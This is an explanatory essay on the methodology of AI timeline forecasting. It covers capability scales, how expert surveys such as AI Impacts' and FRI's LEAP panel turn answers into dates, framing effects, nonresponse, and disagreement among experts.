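The capability index rises by the same amount each year while the horizon grows exponentially, but the two figures in each row describe the same level of AI. The horizon's exponential growth is therefore not evidence that AI is improving faster than the index suggests.

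A forecaster who knows the formula for converting between the two scales gets the same date from both, if they convert the trend as well as the threshold. But the date can depend on the scale when nobody knows how it is spaced beyond today's models. Suppose an index scores the best models of 2024, 2025 and 2026 at 20, 30 and 40, and an AI able to do all of an accountant's work would score 60. If the straight line continues, AI reaches that level in 2028. Another team's scale is identical up to 40 but triples all distances above 40. This puts the accountant's level at 100, which a straight line reaches in 2032.

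Both teams rank all possible systems in the same order, and every existing model has the same value on both scales, so no test result so far can show which team is right. Nguyen and Fithian describe a real version of this problem. They see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising at the present rate with the time humans need, for tasks longer than those METR has used.

### The argument that there is "no good y-axis"

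Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that no existing measure of AI has equal steps in ability itself. Such a measure's numbers would have to correspond closely to the thing measured, which would have to correspond closely to what people care about. Looser connections are good enough for ranking. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a math test is probably better at math than someone who gets 4, but it would be absurd to call them 50% better. Similarly, running speed has excellent units and faster soccer players tend to be better, but nobody measures soccer skill in meters per second.

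Lewis objects that the ECI's equal steps come from the assumed curve. When Ho and colleagues replaced σ with a straight line cut off at the floor and ceiling, both versions accounted for about 86% or 87% of the variation in scores, so the data give little reason to prefer either. Lewis grants that this choice mostly affects small details. He is more concerned that the method assumes a curve of the same shape for every benchmark. If each benchmark could have its own shape, the scores would determine only the order of the models.

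The benchmarks also change as the models do. Ho and colleagues found that progress on their scale sped up around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Around that time, companies were moving to models that reason at length before answering, and test designers were producing many new tests of reasoning. Lewis suggests that the new tests may have made the acceleration look larger than it was, though he considers the evidence far from conclusive.

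If each extra minute of time horizon counted as an equal step in ability, the update from Claude Opus 4.5 (293 minutes) to Opus 4.6 (719 minutes) would be a bigger advance than all earlier progress in AI put together. Counting doublings avoids this result, but it turns exponential growth into linear growth. Lewis suspects that the exponential reflects how people work, because the time a person needs may grow exponentially as tasks become harder for them. Vaintrob has more confidence in time horizons than in most benchmarks because time horizons estimate a real quantity. Both views can be correct, since an hour is a real unit of task length but not a unit of ability.

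A reader of Lewis's essay replied that prediction doesn't require a settled scale. Even the temperature scale is partly a convention, and engineers build models that predict the result they need from whatever they can measure, then check them constantly. There is some evidence that this works for AI. Greg Burnham, in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), found that one general dimension dominates benchmark scores, so a model that does well on some tests usually does well on others. Ho and colleagues fitted their formula for time horizons to about 60% of the models they had data for and tested it on the rest. It accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon.

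The reply is convincing for abilities that are close to what existing models can do. If a task becomes a little easier with each new generation of models, a forecaster can guess how the next generation will do without knowing whether the steps are equal. But long-term forecasts are about levels of ability that no model has come near. The spacing between levels matters most there, and nobody has data on it.

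### Existence, deployment and economic effect

Even with a perfect scale, forecasters would still have to agree on which event counts as reaching the threshold. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the existence of an ability, its deployment and its effect on society. An ability exists once a single system has it, probably inside the company that built the system. It is deployed once widely used products or workflows include it. Its effect on society begins when productivity, jobs or national security measurably change. AI researchers usually forecast when an ability will exist, and economists usually forecast its economic effect.

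Decades can separate these stages. In American manufacturing, the productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after factories first adopted it. Software spreads much faster. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, and highly capable AI might help with its own deployment. But better models and more users don't guarantee higher productivity. Lewis notes that time horizons rose from about one hour to five in 2025 and 2026, while METR's studies of working programmers found effects ranging from a 20% loss in productivity to a 20% gain, with many caveats about the gain.

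Because of delays like these, the researcher in the earlier example, who predicted AGI by 2030, and the economist, who predicted a large effect on jobs by 2045, could both be right. Suppose a company builds AGI in 2030 but releases it only in 2032, after safety testing and a legal dispute. Its customers then need another decade to reorganize their work, and a large effect on employment first appears in the statistics for 2045.

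The two forecasters might still disagree. If the economist expects no effect before 2045 because she thinks AGI won't exist until 2044, then she and the researcher can't both be right. To find out whether they disagree, someone would have to ask each of them when they expect AGI to exist and when they expect it to have that effect.

### Why "human-level" is hard to date even afterwards

Even if everyone agreed to forecast only when human-level AI first exists, the date would be unclear, because AI abilities are uneven. Toby Ord points out in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that AI can quickly do some tasks that would take people an extremely long time, yet struggles with some simple spatial reasoning that people find easy.

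According to Sarma and colleagues, Dan Hendrycks and others tried to handle this by dividing intelligence into ten areas and comparing AI with a well-educated adult in each. GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5 scored 57%, with severe weaknesses in areas such as long-term memory. The remaining areas could be much harder or much easier than the ones already mastered, so a score of 57% doesn't mean that AI had covered 57% of the distance to human level.

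Even in hindsight, historians could disagree about when AI reached human level. Suppose AI overtakes the typical adult in ten abilities, one each in 2018, 2020, 2022, 2023, 2025, 2027, 2030, 2034, 2041 and 2055. A historian who takes "human-level" to mean most of the ten would date it to 2027. One who requires nine would say 2041, and one who requires all ten would say 2055. They agree on every fact, but their dates are up to 28 years apart. Comparing AI with the best experts instead of typical adults, or splitting one of the abilities into two, would also change the dates.

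Forecasting websites such as Metaculus avoid this by setting their conditions in advance. Sarma and colleagues point out that such conditions cover less than most people mean by AGI. Since a narrower target is easier to reach, the websites' dates are probably earlier than those from surveys with a broader definition.

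## How an expert survey turns answers into a date

The best-known survey of AI researchers is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, run by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. It produced the median dates of 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL. Katja Grace has led four rounds, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In October 2025 she wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods that the 2024 results were "coming soon", but the group had not posted them on its blog by May 2026. The survey's newest published dates therefore come from answers researchers gave in October 2023.

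AI Impacts calculated those dates from the answers of about 2,500 people who disagreed widely. The calculation involves several choices, but the wording of the questions affects the median dates more than any of those choices do.

### Who answered

AI Impacts tried to invite everyone who had published in 2022 at six leading venues for AI research: five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. It found email addresses for 20,066 of these researchers, or 92%, according to its results page for the survey, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

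AI Impacts first wrote to two random groups of about 1,000 authors each and offered payment to only one group. Payment increased participation, so AI Impacts then offered everyone $50. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risks, to avoid attracting or putting off people with strong views about the dangers of AI.

About 1,600 of the emails bounced. Of the 18,459 researchers with working addresses, 2,778 (15%) answered at least one question, and 95% of those reached the end of the survey.

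The survey took about 15 minutes because each person saw only some of the questions. It randomly assigned people to estimate the date of either HLMI, which is about tasks, or FAOL, which is about occupations. There were 1,714 answers about HLMI and 774 about FAOL. Because the assignment was random, the two groups should hold similar views, so a large difference between their answers must come from the questions.

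### From three answers to a curve

Each respondent gave three pairs of a probability and a year. AI Impacts split the respondents evenly between two formats. In the fixed-probabilities format, people estimated how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years format, they estimated the chance that HLMI would exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. The FAOL questions worked the same way, except that the last fixed year was 50 years away.

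Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalyzed the data and published the median answer to each question:

| Event | Fixed probabilities: years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Fixed years: chance by each date |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 5, 20 and 50 years | 10%, 30% and 50% in 10, 20 and 40 years |
| FAOL | 40, 70 and 100 years | 0%, 2% and 10% in 10, 20 and 50 years |

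These answers can't be averaged directly, since half of them are in years and the other half are in percentages. AI Impacts therefore turned each person's three points into a complete curve, which gives a probability for every future year. It used the gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at zero on the day of the survey and rise toward 100%. The probability of arrival at a particular time t, in years from the survey, is proportional to:

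t^(k−1) × e^(−t/θ)

The chance of arrival by year t is the area under this curve up to t, divided by the total area. A larger θ stretches the forecast over more years, and k sets its shape. When k is large, the chance of arrival stays close to zero for a while before it climbs. A computer searches for the values of k and θ that minimize the sum of the squared differences between the probabilities the curve gives and the three stated ones.

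A respondent who gives the median answers for HLMI puts its chance at 10% within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. A gamma curve with k = 1.5 and θ = 17 closely fits these answers, giving 10%, 50% and 88%.

The fit isn't always this good, because two adjustable numbers generally can't match three points. Adamczewski found that more than 15% of the curves fitted extremely poorly. One respondent gave a 90% chance of arrival within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Under the fitting rule, this is an error of about ten percentage points, but the curve has cut the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to one in 5,000. Gamma curves also approach 100% eventually, so they can't represent someone who sees a real chance that FAOL will never happen.

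These errors make little difference to the combined forecast. Adamczewski refitted the data with more flexible curves that pass through all three points, and the forecast hardly changed.

### From many curves to one date

To combine the curves, AI Impacts averaged their probabilities year by year. If F1(t) is the first person's chance of arrival by year t, F2(t) is the second person's, and so on up to person n, then:

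combined chance by year t = (F1(t) + F2(t) + … + Fn(t)) / n

The median date is the year in which this average reaches 50%. It can be far from every respondent's own median date. For example, suppose three respondents in 2023, Ana, Boris and Chen, have median dates for HLMI of 2033, 2083 and 2123. To keep the arithmetic simple, all three curves have k = 1, so the chance that HLMI has still not arrived halves every 10 years for Ana, 60 years for Boris and 100 years for Chen.

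| By the year | Ana | Boris | Chen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 50% | 11% | 7% | 23% |
| 2060 | 92% | 35% | 23% | 50% |
| 2083 | 98% | 50% | 34% | 61% |
| 2123 | 100% | 69% | 50% | 73% |

The combined median date is 2060, which is 27 years later than Ana's and 23 years earlier than Boris's. Ana is almost certain that HLMI will exist by then, while Boris and Chen both think it probably won't. None of the three puts the probability at 50%, although a newspaper could report the result as "experts expect HLMI by 2060".

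The example also shows how much one person can affect the early part of the curve. Ana contributes about 17 of the 23 percentage points for 2033. In the survey, a minority had a similar but weaker effect. Their much higher estimates of the chance of HLMI within ten years raised the average to 18%, while the median was 10%.

The FAOL answers come closest to this example. In the curves for 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found two large clusters, one giving FAOL a chance near zero and the other near 100%. The combined median of 2116 is therefore largely a compromise between two camps. After 2116, the combined curve rises very slowly and doesn't reach 80% until 2843, because some respondents gave low probabilities even for the distant future. Views on HLMI also varied widely, but they did not split into two camps.

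Other ways of combining forecasts would be just as defensible. Averaging the three people's median dates would give 2080. Taking the middle probability for each year would give 2083, because Boris's probability is always the middle one. Averaging dates doesn't work on the real survey answers, which have no upper limit. A few people entered enormous numbers, so the mean answer for a 90% chance of FAOL was about a million years.

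Adamczewski preferred the middle probability, but had very low confidence that it was an improvement. With the real data, unlike in the example, using it keeps the median dates for HLMI and FAOL close to the published ones. It mainly narrows the combined forecast, lowering the chances in the early years and raising them in the later ones.

A third rule, which some statisticians recommend, takes the geometric mean of the odds. This gives extreme answers more weight. If one forecaster answers 10% and another lowers their answer from 1% to 0.1%, the ordinary average falls only from 5.5% to about 5%, while the chance given by the geometric mean of the odds falls from about 3.2% to 1.0%. But a single answer of 0% makes the combined chance zero, however many people disagree, and many respondents answered 0% or 100%. To use the rule, Adamczewski would have had to decide how far to move those answers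 away from the extremes, and that decision would have determined much of the result.

Charts of the combined forecast can make researchers seem to agree more than they do. The narrow band that Grace and colleagues draw around the curve is a 95% confidence interval for the average, so it shows how precisely the survey measured average opinion, not how much individual opinions vary. The band was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because more people answered, not because their views had become more similar.

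### The dates from three rounds

AI Impacts used almost the same questions and the same calculation in every round, which gives these median dates:

| Survey | HLMI | FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The date for HLMI moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, and then by 13 years in little more than a year, during which OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The survey's expansion from two venues to six in 2023 doesn't explain the change, because the 58% of respondents who had published at the original two venues had very similar opinions to the full sample.

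The dates for FAOL are harder to interpret. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast moved 28 years further into the future, then it moved 48 years closer. The forecast for HLMI, a nearly identical event, stayed almost the same between 2016 and 2022. If researchers had simply been learning more about how soon machines will be able to do all human work, both dates should have moved in the same direction.

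After such a large change within 14 months, the 2023 dates may no longer describe what researchers think. Between 2023 and 2025, forecasters on Metaculus moved their median date for AGI from 2039 to 2031, according to Grace and colleagues. A newer survey of researchers might also produce earlier dates.

Earlier surveys don't extend this series back in time. Grace and colleagues list eight others, run by different teams from 2009 to 2019. The best known, Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), collected answers in 2012 and 2013. Its median respondent gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by about 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. Though the 50% dates seem close to the 2047 of the latest AI Impacts round, they aren't directly comparable, because Müller and Bostrom used a less demanding definition of HLMI and reported the median of people's answers instead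 of averaging curves.

### How the wording moves the date

The gap between HLMI and FAOL already appears in the raw answers. In the fixed-probabilities format, the median answer was 20 years for an even chance of HLMI and 70 years for an even chance of FAOL. Since the two events should arrive at about the same time, the difference looks like a framing effect, a change in answers caused by a question's wording rather than its content.

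Grace and colleagues point out, however, that the two sets of questions differed in more than their definitions. Only people answering about HLMI were told to assume that scientific activity would continue without major disruption. People answering about FAOL first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an existing occupation they expected to be among the last to be automatable. Someone who has just thought of a particularly difficult job may well give a later date for all jobs. Respondents may also not have thought of an occupation as a collection of tasks.

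Adamczewski treats the questions about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) as versions of one question and gives their answers equal weight. The combined forecast is a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. One reason to combine them is that people given two dates tend to repeat only one. Adamczewski checked 20 academic articles that cite the 2023 survey and found seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

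A combined date would make that kind of selection harder. But if the two questions are about the same event, the two answers can't both be right, and nothing in the data shows that the truth lies between them. If people understood the questions as being about different events, the combined date isn't a forecast of either one. Publishing both dates is less convenient, but it shows how much the date depends on the question.

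The choice between fixed years and fixed probabilities also makes a large difference. The combined forecast for HLMI reached 50% after 17 years (2040) in the fixed-probabilities format and after 34 years (2057) in the fixed-years format. AI Impacts' published date of 2047 mixes the two formats, and using only one would have made it seven years earlier or ten years later.

Both formats ask for points on the same probability curve. Someone who expects a 50% chance of HLMI within 20 years should give that same figure when asked for the chance within 20 years, but the median answer to that question was 30%. Answers about individual occupations also differed between formats. The median estimate of the chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043 was 50%. When other people were asked for the year in which that chance would reach 50%, only about 15% chose 2043 or later.

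The fixed-years format gave later dates in all three rounds. Comparisons between rounds are therefore more trustworthy than any single date, because a bias that stays the same each time largely cancels out. The move from 2060 to 2047 is good evidence that researchers came to expect HLMI sooner, even if both dates are wrong. In 2023, even the format with the later date gave a shorter wait than the 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast.

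AI Impacts also asked researchers a less direct question: how much of the progress needed to reach human level in their own area had taken place since they began working in it. A researcher who has worked for 10 years and thinks the area has covered a third of the distance would need another 20 years at the same speed. The median result was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. This gives the earlier date limited support, because human-level performance in one area of AI is much easier to reach than HLMI, which has to wait for the slowest areas. But the calculation may overstate the time remaining, because it assumes constant speed and 60% of respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field.

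Wording had an even larger effect in FRI's research on estimates of risk. FRI asked members of the public, all college graduates, how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe. One group first saw examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Its estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those of people who answered in the usual way, roughly the difference between 5% and 1 in 20 million.

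Grace doubts that AI researchers would be affected as strongly. In the FAQ, AI Impacts argues that someone who believes the risk is one in a million would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%, which was the median answer to most of the survey's extinction questions. Respondents who had thought a lot about the social effects of advanced AI also gave similar or somewhat higher risks than the others, although they had spent more time in which they could compare AI with other unlikely dangers. To Grace's knowledge, FRI's result has been observed only once.

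These replies are reasonable, and the finding has limited relevance to timelines anyway, because most of the probabilities in a timeline lie between 10% and 90%, where an answer can't be wrong by a factor of a million. But the survey's own framing effects are large enough to change a plan. A government that expects HLMI in 2040 has 17 years from the survey to prepare, while one that expects it in 2057 has 34.

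### Objections and replies

Critics of the survey often start with nonresponse, since 85% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted did not take part. The published dates describe the whole group only if nonrespondents think much like respondents. Suppose respondents gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 on average, but nonrespondents would have given 40%. The average for the whole group would then be 41.5%.

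AI Impacts replies that its response rate is normal for a survey of this size. A review of 199 surveys found a median rate of 26%, but suggested that about 10% was typical for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A larger survey of AI researchers, reported in 2025, had a response rate of only 4%. This shows that AI Impacts ran its survey competently, but the results can still be biased even with a normal response rate.

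AI Impacts compared respondents with non-respondents by looking up demographic details for many of the people who had not answered. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average, and women were 66% as likely. Women made up only about a tenth of the researchers, so their lower participation could not have changed the results much. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were 84% as likely to take part, and they expected HLMI sooner than others did. Correcting for their lower participation would make the combined date slightly earlier.

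Demographic checks can't show whether people stayed away because of their opinions about AI. In 2024 AI Impacts invited non-respondents to explain why they had declined. Only 12 of the tens of thousands did, which is too few to tell us much. Two of them gave reasons such as not wanting to draw attention to long-term risks. Stronger evidence is that respondents who had thought little about the social effects of advanced AI gave the same median risk of extinction, 5%, as the whole sample. This makes it unlikely that worried researchers drove up the risk estimate by answering more often. The dates could still be biased, since someone can expect HLMI soon without being worried about it.

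The choice of whom to invite may also bias a survey. Sarma and colleagues note that surveys of AI researchers may overrepresent people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Someone who thinks AI will make little progress is less likely to make a career of it. Even a 100% response rate would not remove this bias.

Another objection is that only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when AI will become smarter than people. Grace and colleagues cite this figure, and a similar one (10.3%) for the social effects of such AI, as evidence that few respondents had an ideological stake in the subject. They are probably right, but the 7.6% figure also means that more than nine in ten were estimating a date they had not studied closely, in a survey that took 15 minutes. We would expect people who form an opinion while answering to be sensitive to how a question is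 worded.

Grace and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers are not trained forecasters. They write that experts on a subject often predict poorly, and that answers varied so widely that most respondents must be far from the truth. But they argue that the average of many poor guesses can still be fairly accurate.

Averaging works when people's errors are independent of each other. If each of the 1,714 people who answered about HLMI were typically wrong by 30 years, some too early and others too late, the errors would mostly cancel and the average would typically be off by less than a year. But if the format of a question makes everyone's answer ten years too late, the average is also ten years too late, no matter how many people answer. The framing effects show that the survey has such shared errors. A larger sample therefore wouldn't make 2047 much more reliable as a forecast, although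 it would measure researchers' average answer more precisely.

Some critics go further and argue that nobody, including AI researchers, has a valid technical basis for such predictions, so publishing them is misleading. Grace replies that decisions about AI already depend on guesses about its future. Even a government that decides not to regulate a technology is betting on how it will develop. Grace argues that when no trustworthy model exists, the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the decision-maker's unstated guesses. Grace still calls the survey's forecasts "rough estimates" and recommends responding to them with further analysis instead of acting on the exact numbers.

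Rough estimates can still refute a confident claim. The median respondent gave HLMI an even chance within 20 years in one question format and within 40 years in the other, so a politician would be wrong to say that AI researchers consider it a matter for the distant future. But a critic could cite the FAOL answers from the same survey, where the median respondent gave only a 10% chance within 50 years when asked about fixed dates.

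## How far apart the experts are

The survey respondents whose median date for HLMI was 2047 were unsure of their own forecasts and also disagreed with one another. A combined forecast can be wide because experts each think AGI could arrive at any time between 2030 and 2080, or because one is confident about 2030 and another about 2080. In the second case, at least one of them must be badly wrong.

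### Uncertainty and disagreement

Statisticians usually measure spread by the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. Its square root is the standard deviation. If we average several people's probability curves with equal weights, the variance of the combined curve has two parts:

total variance = average variance within persons + variance between persons' means

Suppose two panels, each with two experts, forecast when AGI will arrive. On panel A, both experts have a mean date of 2050 and a standard deviation of 20 years. On panel B, the experts' mean dates are 2034 and 2066, each with a standard deviation of 12 years.

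| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Average variance within persons | 20² = 400 | 12² = 144 |
| Variance between persons' means | 0 | 16² = 256 |
| Total variance | 400 | 400 |
| Share due to disagreement | 0% | 64% |

Both combined forecasts have a mean of 2050 and a standard deviation of 20 years, so those two numbers don't show which panel's experts disagree with each other. Yet if each expert's forecast is bell-shaped, the panel B expert who expects AGI around 2034 sees less than a 1% chance of it arriving in 2066 or later.

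### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

To measure both parts, researchers have to ask each expert for a range as well as a best guess. FRI does this in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which it started in June 2025 and plans to survey every month for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts: 119 policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. FRI looked for people policymakers would be likely to consult, such as researchers whose papers are often cited. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

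FRI pays the experts about $167 per survey. It also sets detailed rules for judging the answers, so it can offer prizes for accurate forecasts. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey of five or six questions, about three times as long as AI Impacts' survey took. Because the same people answer repeatedly, FRI can also tell whether forecasts shifted because experts changed their minds or because different experts responded.

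The panel also has a nonresponse problem. Of the 4,013 people on FRI's expanded candidate lists, only 280 (7%) took part, and others joined through recommendations. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct resources to where they do the most good, made up 28% of respondents but 14% of those invited. FRI counted working on AI safety as such a tie. Employees of the leading AI companies were underrepresented, at 8% instead of 18%. FRI reweighted the answers to correct for these and other differences, and the results barely changed. Like AI Impacts' checks, reweighting can't rule out bias from opinions that nobody measured.

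On many questions, experts give a median and two quartiles, the values they think the true answer has a 25% and a 75% chance of falling below. Murphy and colleagues fitted a curve to each expert's answers and used these curves to split the variance of the combined forecast into two parts. Across all these questions, experts' own uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variance and disagreement between them for 51%. If every expert became certain of their own mean forecast, the standard deviation of the combined forecast would therefore fall by only about 29%.

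For one question, experts forecast the share of US work hours in which people will use generative AI. The median forecast for 2030 was 18%. A quarter of the experts gave medians of 9% or less, and a quarter gave 30% or more. The typical expert's own 25th and 75th percentiles were 9% and 28%, so the spread between experts was about as wide as the typical expert's own uncertainty.

Disagreement on this question also grew faster than individual uncertainty as the experts looked further ahead. The standard deviation of the combined forecast rose from 5.7 percentage points for 2025 to 22 for 2030, and the share of variance due to disagreement rose from 35% to 47%. These figures imply that individual uncertainty rose from about 4.6 to 16 points, and disagreement from about 3.4 to 15. Five years is short compared with most AGI timelines. For 2040, the most optimistic quarter of experts expected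 drugs discovered with AI to bring in most of the sales revenue from newly approved US drugs, while the least optimistic quarter expected less than 10%.

### The panel's dates for AGI

FRI asked about AGI in Wave 8 of the panel's survey, between April 20 and May 11, 2026. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. In each occupation, the system must do this on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Panelists gave the probability that more than half of the panel will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Then, assuming this happens, they estimated when.

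The median expert gave an 80% chance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. If it happens, the median date is 2050, with quartiles of 2039 and 2065. These dates leave out the 20% chance that the panel won't recognize AGI this century. To include it, we multiply each conditional probability by 0.8:

| AGI recognized by | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
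|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| Before 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5/0.8). That is halfway between the conditional figures for 2050 and 2065, which puts the overall median date in the late 2050s. Without the condition, 2050 is therefore seven or eight years too early as the experts' median date.

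The calculation is approximate because it combines medians of separate answers. The expert with the median probability may not be the one with the median date, and experts who doubted that AGI would arrive at all may also have given later dates. An exact result would require multiplying each expert's probability by that expert's curve, then combining the results.

The 26-year range from 2039 to 2065 measures the typical expert's own uncertainty and leaves out disagreement between experts. If disagreement contributes half of the variance for this question, as it does across the panel's earlier questions, the middle half of the combined forecast is about 1.4 times as wide, or about 37 years.

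The Forecasting Research Institute has since asked the panel about other subjects. Wave 9 covered risks such as global catastrophes and cybercrime. In Wave 10, held in June and July 2026, panelists forecast AI's benefits under different rates of progress, according to the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. The median expert expected US life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 if AI progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. These forecasts don't update the dates for AGI.

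### Predicting what the panel will say

FRI lets the panel decide what has happened so that forecasts like these can be scored. This approach led to a dispute over Wave 1, in which FRI described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. It asked experts to predict what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer was 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress. In its November 2025 report, FRI presented these figures as the chances of each scenario.

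Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that a share of votes is not a probability. A forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, showed how far apart the two numbers can be even for a panelist who reasons perfectly.

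For example, suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 20% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% otherwise. Her expected vote share for "rapid" is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10%, or 26%. That is her best answer if FRI scores the squared error, as titotal says it does. If FRI scored the absolute error, her best answer would be 10%, the more likely of the two results. Neither answer is the 20% that readers of the report wanted to know. Some panelists probably gave their own probability of rapid progress by mistake, as one superforecaster said he had done, so the average mixes answers to different questions.

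By early December 2025, FRI had corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Connacher Murphy, one of the report's authors, still defended the design, pointing out that predictions about the panel let FRI reward accuracy. Ezra Karger, another author, argued that the problem didn't greatly affect the report's main findings, each of which rests on several pieces of evidence. titotal agreed that an error in one of 18 questions doesn't invalidate the rest, but recommended also asking panelists directly for their own probabilities.

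Bouchard also thought the slow scenario was too ambitious. In that scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots can load and unload dishwashers in some homes. Panelists who expected less had no lower scenario to choose and might have raised their expectations. Murphy replied that "best matching" covered slower progress too, and that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already happened. If so, panelists disagreed about what AI could do in 2025 as well as about its future.

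The AGI question in Wave 8 avoids the main confusion because FRI asked for a probability. But the answers still combine beliefs about AI with beliefs about how the panel would vote. An expert who expects AGI in 2045, followed by five years of argument over whether it qualifies, should answer 2050. She also has to imagine how the panel would vote then, although FRI has committed to running the panel for only three years.

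### Forecasts from different groups

Some other groups expect human-level AI much sooner than the panel does.

| Group and time of forecast | What they forecast | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI company leaders, 2025 | Human-level or superhuman AI | 2026–2029 |
| AI Digest respondents, for the 2025 survey | AI better than people at every cognitive task | Median of 2030 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | HLMI | Median of 2047 |
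| LEAP superforecasters, 2026 | AGI recognized by the panel | 40% chance by 2047 |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AGI recognized by the panel | Median in the late 2050s |

The company leaders' dates come from their public statements, as summarized by Murphy and colleagues. The leaders usually don't give probabilities, so it is unclear whether one who names 2027 means an even chance or something closer to a hope. 80,000 Hours says these leaders know more than anyone about the next generation of models but also want to raise money.

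The median of 2030 comes from 413 entrants in a public forecasting contest about AI in 2025, run by the website AI Digest. The contest also used the term HLMI, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, but its definition covered only cognitive tasks. This threshold is easier to reach than the HLMI of the AI Impacts survey, which includes physical work. The entrants were also interested enough in AI to enter, so their median is weak evidence of what experts in general expect.

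The panel's date is about ten years later than the AI researchers' date, and differences in definition don't explain the gap, because the panel's target looks easier. Its AGI needs no physical abilities and may cost up to five times as much as a person, whereas HLMI must do every task better and more cheaply than people. The panel's AGI must also be on sale and recognized by a majority of panelists, which could add some delay. The panel answered more than two years after the researchers, following a period of rapid progress, so its date might be expected to be earlier.

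In the panel's first three waves, Murphy and colleagues found that computer scientists, economists, industry employees and policy researchers gave similar forecasts, with few statistically significant differences. Superforecasters expected slightly less progress than experts, but not on every question. In Wave 8, superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, while experts expected it by 2030.

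### Disagreement about AI's economic effects

Economists who forecast AI's effect on growth have to judge both how capable AI will become and what capable AI will do to the economy. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these judgments in a survey of 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy research, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago published the results as a working paper, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, co-written by FRI researchers. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents about eight hours on average.

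Respondents gave the probabilities of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. They then forecast the US economy overall and under each scenario. These are the median forecasts for annual growth in 2045–2049, with the range that the typical respondent considered 80% likely after rapid progress:

| Group | Growth overall | Growth after rapid AI progress | 80% range after rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
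| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

The groups' median growth forecasts assuming rapid progress are less than two percentage points apart, while the typical economist's own range covers six points. The economists expected growth close to the recent rate even though, on average, they gave moderate or rapid progress a 61% chance. The reason they gave most often was that earlier technologies had spread slowly.

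The separate forecasts for each scenario can show why experts disagree. Suppose one economist gives rapid progress a 10% chance and expects 4% growth if it happens and 2% otherwise. Her overall forecast is 2.2%. A colleague who expects the same growth in each case but gives rapid progress a 30% chance forecasts 2.6%. Another colleague, who differs from her only in expecting 10% growth if rapid progress happens, forecasts 2.8%. A survey that collected only overall forecasts wouldn't show that her colleagues disagree with her for different reasons.

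Karger and colleagues broke down the variance in experts' forecasts and found that it came mainly from differing views about the economic effects of highly capable AI, and less from differing views about the pace of AI progress. Cunningham had argued in 2025 that forecasters mostly accept the same economic logic and disagree about whether such AI will arrive. If Karger and colleagues are right, experts who agreed on a date for AGI would still disagree about what happens to growth and jobs afterward.

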